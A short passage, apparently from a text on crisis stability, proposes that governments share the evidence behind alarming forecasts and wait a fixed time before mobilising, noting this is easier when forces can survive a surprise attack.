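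Governments could also agree to share the evidence behind an alarming forecast and wait a fixed time before mobilising. In the example, B could then have told A that the first report was false. Governments would accept such an agreement most easily if their forces could survive a surprise attack, because waiting a day would then add little risk.
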